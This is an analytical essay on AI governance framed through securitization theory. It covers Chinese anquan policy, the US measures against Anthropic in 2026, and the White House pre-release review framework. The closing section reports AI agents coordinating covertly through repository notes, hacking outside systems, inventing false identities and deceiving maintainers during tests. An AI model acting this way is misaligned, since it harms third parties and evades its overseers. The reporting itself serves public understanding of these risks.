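### One word for safety and security

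The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". According to Vuori, it entered the language from Japanese in 1915, and at first it described things such as safety lamps for miners. Mao distrusted the idea of security because stability was at odds with permanent revolution, and he used the word fewer than seventy times on formal occasions. His successors made it respectable. In 2014 Xi Jinping announced a "holistic" concept of national security that covered eleven areas, with politics first and science and technology among the others. Because this doctrine already covers science and technology, officials don't need to argue that AI is a matter of national security.

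Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang studied the effects of this vocabulary in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, which compares official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. The texts include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Guo and Zhang used semantic network analysis, which maps terms that tend to appear close together. Their software moved a fifteen-word window along each text, recorded which terms appeared in it together, and linked those that did so more often than chance would predict. It also kept some links for key terms such as "safety" based on raw counts.

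They measured the strength of an association with a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. "Stability" has the highest score with *anquan*, at 0.24. Of the 135 windows containing "stability", 128 also contained *anquan*, while the study's figures imply that about 50 would have done so by chance.

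Guo and Zhang also counted each term's links and calculated which terms were linked to other influential terms. They treated the second measure as a sign of how officials put policy into practice. Judging by the scores, each network contains fifty terms, so a term can have at most 49 links.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | "High risk" (18) | "Risk" (19) | *Anquan* (14) |
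| Most influential terms | Conformity assessment, outside inspection bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest associates of "safety" or *anquan* | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, testing |
| Uses of the closest associate | 83 | Apparently 1 | About 9 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale. American officials treat it as a system that engineers can make more reliable, and leave much of the work to sector-specific agencies. Chinese officials treat it as part of the country's social infrastructure and hold service providers responsible for keeping its output compatible with political order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it would obstruct cooperation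 even among governments that sincerely wanted it.

The evidence for these contrasts is uneven, as the last row of the table shows. A word that occurs once falls into fifteen successive windows, and the study reports fifteen windows each for "robustness" and "reliability". The American idea of safety as engineering performance therefore seems to depend on a single use of each word. The European result is based on much more text, and the Chinese result on an amount between the two. Guo and Zhang name some of their documents but do not say how many they used.

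Their description of *anquan* as a "super-node" is also too strong. The term has 14 links, the same number as "safety" has in the European and American networks, even though *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". They call it a bridge between technical terms and political goals, but it scores 0.05 on their own measure of bridging, compared with 0.30 for "R&D". That measure is the share of shortest paths between other terms that pass through a given term.

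The finding about content is more convincing. "Generated content", "labelling", "add" and "service provider" are among the most influential Chinese terms, which suggests that officials pay close attention to what AI systems publish and who is responsible for it. One detailed regulation on labelling could explain much of this cluster, though the regulation would still be evidence of that attention.

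Guo and Zhang go further and reject the idea that the great powers are competing over a single asset. The texts they analyze are mostly about regulation, so they can't support that conclusion. The published list of American terms includes "discrimination" and "privacy" but neither "China" nor "competition", so documents about the AI race have little weight in the analysis. A government can regulate chatbots for social stability and still try to build better models than its rival. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that written policy may differ from enforcement and suggest fieldwork to check.

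### From security language to control over companies

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese officials feared losing ground in the technological competition and also saw foreign AI as a threat to the party's ideology and hold on power, according to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025). They responded with rules for generative AI meant to preserve domestic stability while China improved its own models.

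A national technical committee on information security wrote a 2024 security standard for generative AI, which is quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). The standard's main risks for training data and AI output include content that "incites the subversion of state power", harms the nation's image or damages social stability. The committee also urged caution about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The standard therefore uses *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", to cover political dissent as well as AI capabilities that worry scientists concerned about extinction.

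A committee of specialists wrote security into a technical standard, much as the Paris School would expect, and no Chinese leader had to give a dramatic speech first. The demand for political content control was far older than AI. The party had securitized dissent decades earlier, and AI companies inherited the restrictions when their products began to produce text for the public. The measure is routine by Chinese standards, but it gives the state considerable power over what the companies can sell.

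Several scholars describe the Chinese state as working with its AI companies rather than simply commanding them. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that both central and local government have taken a "subtle and collaborative approach". Wu (2025) finds that technology companies increasingly regulate AI alongside the authorities, and that local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with policy. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) describes Chinese AI policymaking as "highly contested" among many actors and the national policy logic as "prudent but accommodative". These accounts fit Zeng's account of mobilisation, since a government that needs companies to innovate has to leave them some freedom.

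The China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, added a new group of speakers on AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its creation as a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China, but notes that it faces substantial domestic challenges. The association's name pairs safety with development, and its members will presumably find it easier to ask for testing than for a halt to development.

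In March 2026 the government published its fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities. According to Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics*, the planners present AI as both a driver of economic growth and a pillar of national security, and want it used throughout society. Party leaders also want AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". "Controllable" could describe a system that obeys its operators, a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects, or a supply chain that no foreign government can cut. Engineers, censors and industrial planners can therefore all support the slogan without agreeing on what it requires.

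The plan will make the country depend more on AI companies, which gives officials more reason to control them but also makes clumsy control more harmful. There is good evidence that the government controls content. Treating the companies as strategic assets would involve other measures, such as limits on where their researchers travel, who buys their shares or whether they publish their model weights. Published plans are a poor guide to these measures because much of the authority in the party-state is informal. For example, an official may be able to keep a founder in the country just by telephoning.

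## The American government's measures against Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models, filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026 after the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Such lawsuits may make officials' emails public. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Officials had presented the lab itself as the threat in March, but in June they feared what foreigners might do with its models.

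### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the military used the model. The Pentagon did not object to the limits at first. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon added an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

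That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, later ordered similar wording into every AI contract, in the same January 2026 memorandum in which he took an AI arms race for granted. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own.

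On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat the same product as both too dangerous to use and essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump wrote on social media that Anthropic's selfishness was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk", and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but expected the company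 to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the company became a greater risk as it insisted on its terms and criticised the Pentagon through the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March.

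### A law against saboteurs

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and a law Congress wrote in 2010, when it feared that foreign intelligence services or terrorists could slip malicious code into equipment bought on a global market. Under the 2010 law, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or tamper with a national security system, for instance by planting a harmful function in it. Before excluding a supplier under that law, the secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials more typically apply the supply chain risk label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

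Anthropic challenged the 2010-law designation in California and the 2018-law designation in Washington. The two courts reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the constitutional protection of speech, and had given it no chance to answer the charges beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it.

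By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract and written that they were "very close".

The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design"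 to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words point to different threats. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

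The case was still open in November, so the designation under the 2018 law stands and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. After the California ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

### Eighteen days in June

Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Within weeks, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports that Lin cited.

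At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The rule covered foreign people inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, presumably because an online service cannot quickly check each user's citizenship. Its older models stayed available.

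*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a hectic day before the letter. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that the weakness concerned limits on certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

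On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Rasser dates the public return of Fable 5 to 30 June, but Anthropic said in a notice that day, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

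### Is an answer from a chatbot an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises controls on what American companies may send abroad. He used an "is informed" letter, in which officials confidentially notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Export controls had covered software before, most famously encryption in the 1990s, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their extension to AI models and access to those models unprecedented.

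For people inside the United States, the order depended on the concept of a deemed export. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a French colleague in the same office, the law can treat this as an export to France. To count as a deemed export, the transaction has to be a "release" of technology or source code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot counts as an export. A Fable user types a request and reads the reply without seeing the model's weights, design or code. The Commerce Department had stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. On this reading, the department could control which foreign employees handled the weights, since the weights are the model, but not which foreign residents asked the model questions.

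The department's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If foreign labs can extract a model's abilities this way, access to the model starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Anthropic had often warned about distillation by Chinese labs, and Amodei had long asked for tighter export controls on chips, so the company had helped make the argument that officials could now use against it.

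But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. People can work backwards from object code to something like the source code that programmers wrote, though this is slow and difficult. It would be strange for the possibility of slow extraction to matter for a chatbot's answers but not for object code.

The letter's scope is harder to defend. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but restricted everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so a Canadian civilian needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. He also did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

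Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June. It argued that no legal authority permitted the directive, and that the models' output counts as information, which a related sanctions law protects from such controls. The government withdrew the directive a week later. In late July, Rasser still called the legal question unsettled.

### The two measures compared

| | March designation | June letter |
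|---|---|---|
| Who spoke? | Trump and Hegseth on social media, then Michael in a memo | Lutnick in a confidential letter, after a reported warning from Amazon |
| To protect what? | Soldiers' lives and elected leaders' command of the military | National security, in general terms |
| From what? | Anthropic | Foreign military intelligence with access to the models |
| Before which audience? | The public and military contractors, later the courts | Probably a few senior officials |
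| With what measure? | A government-wide ban, exclusion from Pentagon systems and a boycott by contractors | A licence requirement, which led to a worldwide shutdown |

The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic without securitizing anything, since militaries routinely change suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The extraordinary steps were using a law against saboteurs in a dispute over contract terms and trying to cut a domestic company off from every business that works with the military. Over a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

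Amodei also used the language of danger. In a January essay, he had called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Both sides claimed to be protecting American democracy, Hegseth from unelected executives who would overrule the commander-in-chief and Amodei from a government that could use AI against its own citizens. However, Amodei asked for a contract clause, which is an ordinary request even when the reasons for it are dramatic.

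In the Copenhagen School's account, an actor persuades an audience and then takes the measure. Hegseth reversed this order, taking the measure first and seeking acceptance from judges later. The courts were the audience, and one of them refused. The appeals court could let the measure stand without endorsing the claim that Anthropic endangered the nation's survival. It only had to find that such judgements belong to the Pentagon, which is much easier to accept.

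### Securitization without a speech

The June letter is hard to explain with securitization theory, which is built on public speech. Lutnick wrote to one company and announced nothing. The public learned of the order from Anthropic that evening, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, by which time Reuters had also obtained it. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the stated fear was exploitation by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic was the only addressee, but it was not an audience in the theory's sense, because it had to obey whether or not it was convinced.

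Perhaps the audience was inside the government. If the reports are right, Jassy convinced Bessent that the weakness was serious, which led Lutnick, who had the legal power, to act. This fits Balzacq's idea of an enabling audience, whose agreement empowers somebody to act, well enough. But nobody outside their conversation knows whether Jassy described the weakness as a threat to survival or as a software fault, so researchers can't tell whether he made a securitizing move.

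The persuasion may instead have happened in 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act and allowed interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An official who uses that power today does not need to make the case again. The Paris School would expect this, since it looks for security in the routine work of officials. But on that view every confidential licence letter is securitization, including ordinary ones about machine tools. Placing the persuasion in 2018 also assumes that Congress had already accepted a use of the law that specialists found unprecedented in 2026.

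In E-International Relations' *Interview*, the security scholar Rita Floyd says that audiences mostly consent tacitly. Floyd distinguishes a merely rhetorical securitization from a full one, in which somebody also changes their behaviour. In June, behaviour changed drastically with hardly any rhetoric. Tacit consent means little here, because people cannot consent to an argument they have not heard. Anthropic's customers lost the models whether they agreed or not, much as the Chinese citizens Vuori describes can comply with an ideology without believing it.

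In a reply to Floyd, Paul Roe describes the extraordinary politics of the Copenhagen School as "silence and speed", in contrast to the slow debate of normal lawmaking. The June order had both. It is best recorded as an extraordinary measure rather than a securitization, because nobody has shown that an audience accepted it. A researcher who infers acceptance from the measure itself can no longer find a case in which the theory fails.

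Secrecy may also help a government in court. The posts of 27 February hurt the Pentagon in California, where Lin quoted them as evidence that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. A confidential letter without details gives a judge far less to quote. There is no sign that Lutnick chose secrecy for this reason, and such letters are normally confidential. But if officials learn that public securitizing moves lose in court and confidential orders do not, researchers who study speeches will miss some of the most important cases.

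### Floyd's test of a just securitization

Most securitization scholars describe how officials use security language and leave readers to infer that they disapprove. Floyd, in *The Morality of Security*, set out to say when securitization is morally permissible, adapting the centuries-old tradition of just war theory. Unlike Wæver, Floyd insists that some threats are real whether or not anyone talks about them, and that only a real one can justify breaking the rules. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, gives five conditions for starting a securitization:

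- The threat must be real, and likely enough to endanger the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species.
- The referent object must deserve protection. A state qualifies if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
- The actor must sincerely intend to protect that object.
- The expected good must be greater than the expected harm.
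- Securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Once securitization has begun, the measures should also address only the threat that justified them, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Floyd (2019), in *Just Conduct in Securitization*, rules out measures that exceed the threat or are really aimed at another issue. An actor that meets all the conditions may securitize but has no duty to. According to *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a duty arises only after less harmful options have demonstrably failed in practice.

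### Testing the March designation

The government's best case is that a supplier with strong moral objections to some military work could train a new version of its model to do that work badly. The Pentagon's tests might miss this, because AI models are opaque even to their makers. This argument doesn't require evidence that Anthropic has sabotaged anything. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported a related argument, that the military could not rely on a company that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views. A Lawfare analysis considers the designation unlawful but accepts that Claude raises real concerns about the vendor's reliability. A model that failed in battle could get soldiers killed. Soldiers clearly deserve protection, and Floyd counts threats to individual lives, so the fear at least concerns a kind of harm that could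 justify securitization.

However, the fear of sabotage applies to every AI lab. Anthropic differed from the others in having argued with the Pentagon in public, and a company planning secret sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The government's conduct also casts doubt on its sincerity, since officials kept negotiating with Anthropic and others adopted its newest model for sensitive work.

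The boycott by contractors fails Floyd's test even if the fear was justified. If a caterer that supplies an army base uses Claude to write its menus, that has no bearing on the safety of weapons systems. The government conceded in court that no law authorised the ban and stopped defending it.

Excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems is harder to judge, but on the evidence so far it was probably unjustified as well. Two appeals judges, who were reviewing this narrower measure, found the government's fear reasonable. But ordinary procurement rules offered a less harmful way to stop using Claude. The government replied that those rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that the ordinary rules seem to cover subcontractors anyway. Hegseth's notices to Congress should have discussed the less intrusive measures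 he had considered, but he only asserted that there were none.

### Testing the June letter

There is a stronger case that the June measure responded to a real danger. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to anyone planning an attack, and its safeguards are part of what makes public release tolerable. If officials had credible evidence that foreign intelligence services could bypass those safeguards, waiting for a public hearing would have been reckless. They also had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the details of the weakness would have helped others exploit it. The order was broad, but officials narrowed it after two weeks and lifted it after eighteen days, so it looks like a reasonable precaution.

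Critics can accept much of this and still object that officials could have explained the details to Anthropic in private, since the company needed them to fix the fault. Officials could also have asked for tighter limits on the affected tasks, or named the countries they were worried about. The approved list of 26 June shows that a narrower order was possible, though officials may have needed the time to draw it up. The shutdown also took the models away from people who used them to repair software, including people in allied countries. Some suspected that the order was further retaliation for the dispute with the Pentagon, but Rasser's criticism does not depend on that. Trump had signed an executive order on AI innovation and security ten days before the letter, but in Rasser's view the government still had no trusted process for checking a claim like Amazon's, and even a sound technical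 case needs one.

Whether the order was justified under Floyd's theory depends on evidence that the government has not released. If the weakness let a hostile service do serious damage, the order may have been justified, apart from its excessive reach. If the weakness was as narrow as Anthropic maintained, it threatened no one's survival and the order fails Floyd's first condition. Floyd hoped that the theory would help the public hold officials to account, but the letter does not describe the threat, so the public can hardly judge it.

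The criminologist Ian Loader points out that Floyd's conditions do not require the audience to regard the measure as legitimate. An official could meet all of them in secret. Floyd's reason is that a referent object meeting basic human needs already provides much of the protection this requirement would add. This seems too generous to governments. Even a decent state can be wrong about a particular company, and the company or its customers may be the first to know. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A confidential hearing with an independent technical expert would have kept the weakness secret while still giving someone the chance to say no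 to the measure.

Floyd also argues that officials ending a securitization should lift the measures as soon as the threat has gone, preferably say so in public, and repair the damage so that the issue is not securitized again. An unjust securitization, in Floyd's view, must end immediately. Lutnick withdrew the June controls publicly, in a post on X, but neither he nor Anthropic had explained what the company's commitment on future releases involved.

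## Government review of new models and the treatment of labs as strategic assets

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI labs to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models under export law. By August, analysts with quite different politics were calling the result a licensing system, although the order describes the review as voluntary, Congress had passed no law on the subject, and nobody had declared an emergency.

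### What the order provides

The order grew out of alarm over Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April and judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at hacking. That month, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent questioned the heads of major AI companies about the security of their models, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements.

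Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly received calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The signed order gives the government 30 days with each model (IAPP, *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*), down from 90 in the unsigned draft.

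*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret systems, then decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. A lab that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model next, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

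The 30 days end when the model goes to those partners, and the order sets no limit on the time between their access and public release. If officials took longer than 30 days, a lab could not sue under the order, because, like most executive orders, it creates no legally enforceable rights.

Trump also disclaimed any plan to license AI. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit applies only to that section, so the Commerce Department remained free to use export law against Anthropic.

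The order uses mild language, mentioning "new national security considerations" and unnamed adversaries, and most of its early deadlines concern the defence of government computers. Its wording is closer to risk-based than threat-based securitization, since it names no enemy and sets up a precaution with no end date. Its secrecy is more unusual, because an AI lab learns the threshold for a covered model only if officials choose to share it, whereas an aircraft maker can read the safety standards its aircraft must meet.

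### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. An official said the White House would not share something with everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

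The next day White House staff described the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies. Those present agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). People briefed on the meetings then told reporters some of the framework's contents, which appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| | In the published order | In press reports | Undisclosed |
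|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those with advanced hacking abilities | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks | The threshold |
| Who decides? | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Officials from several agencies carry out the review | How they settle disagreements |
| When? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Labs should submit nearly finished models | How long partners may have a model to themselves |
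| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by the lab and the government | No names | Whether foreign governments qualify |
| Can the lab's own staff use the model? | No rule | Only with limits and detailed logs | How strict the limits are |

Accounts differ on how much the labs knew beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people who said these firms had not seen the details before the briefing. Both could be true if the labs commented on an outline. In either case, the largest labs had some influence over the rules, unlike companies that were left out of the discussions.

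Even the companies present did not get clear definitions of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Smaller labs and makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved. The framework excludes open-weight models, although the Chinese models that most worry US policymakers are open-weight.

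### Why critics call it licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together work as licensing, though he concedes that no single step does. In his account, the government now sets the standard, decides who gets a model early, and influences when the public gets it. The June action against Anthropic also showed labs what could happen if they displeased officials.

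His best evidence is OpenAI's conduct. On 26 June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. OpenAI had said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

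Criticism also came from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, including the officials who granted approval, knew what a lab had to do to get it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the system "almost vibes-based" (Politico, cited in PYMNTS).

"Licensing" describes the effect on the labs better than it describes the procedure. Unlike most applicants for an ordinary licence, OpenAI had no published requirements to meet and no formal refusal to appeal against. It may also have had its own reasons for wanting a cautious launch, and the evidence covers only two companies in one month. Still, the government's letter had just put a rival's models out of use, so OpenAI's executives would have been reckless to treat the request as optional.

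Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to a president doing so alone and in secret. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but the public would have no way to find out. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on 13 October, reports that the framework was still unreleased and the list of covered models still unknown.

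### What a strategic asset is in practice

A strategic asset is a company or technology that a government considers necessary to national power and so seeks to protect or control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the June order treats AI as both "a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". In the terms of securitization theory, this makes the lab both part of the referent object and a possible source of the threat. This helps explain how officials could adopt Anthropic's Mythos for government cybersecurity while fighting in court to keep the company's models out of the Pentagon.

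Protecting a lab means helping it guard what it would normally guard itself. *After Mythos*, a memo Rosen and Covino wrote before the order, proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to AI labs and their data centres to help detect intruders. This help would be voluntary. The memo also proposes federal standards for high-security data centres with tamper-resistant hardware, and a small trial to find out what such security would cost.

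Trump adopted part of this approach on 5 June in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI. These agencies must also make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, so the government expects access to the models in return for its protection.

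Later proposals give the federal government a larger duty. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) argue that advanced AI has gone from being commercial software to being seen as a national asset, and they want independent oversight of it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that lab security is a national responsibility, "not a private business decision".

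Treating a lab's security as a national responsibility has large consequences for the company. Suppose a lab wants to rent computing power from a cheaper data centre abroad. Its managers would normally weigh the savings against the risk of theft. If security is a national responsibility, an official may be able to block the deal because a theft would also harm people outside the lab. Officials could restrict hiring foreign engineers and publishing model weights for the same reason. Someone can support protecting labs without supporting all of these controls, but an agency responsible for an asset's safety will want a say in how its owner uses it.

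### The case for treating labs this way

Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A thief who copied the weights of the best model could close that gap in a day. Other companies and countries that depend on the lead would share the loss, so a lab acting alone has too little reason to pay to protect the weights. This ordinary economic argument for public help does not depend on a threat to anyone's survival.

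The danger from hacking abilities is also well supported. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview before any official ordered it to, even though this somewhat reduced its sales. A bank or a rural hospital can't test a new model's ability to break into its systems before attackers get the model, so giving defenders a few weeks' head start makes sense. The order also calls for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

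Models have also attacked outside systems during tests, and the best documented case is OpenAI's. Two of its researchers told a security conference in August that agents working with an unreleased model had struggled with their assigned tasks in May and begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a sort of message board, where the agents shared partial hacking methods and divided up the work. The episode ended in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

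Some other cases were not really escapes. An outside contractor misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and accidentally gave the model internet access, and it broke into another company's system. Britain's AI Security Institute counted nineteen unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in July, seventeen by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including inventing false identities and deceiving software maintainers. But the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off important safeguards. These incidents are strong evidence that models will attack outsiders when they have the opportunity, but weaker evidence that they can escape a well-built sandbox.

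These cases also show a gap in the American review, because all of the models caused damage during testing, whereas the framework encourages labs to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. A lab could run a dangerous model internally for months before the 30 days began. For this reason, Rosen and Covino had asked for evaluations of internal models. Government custody also carries risks. The British tests took place at a state institute, and the Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

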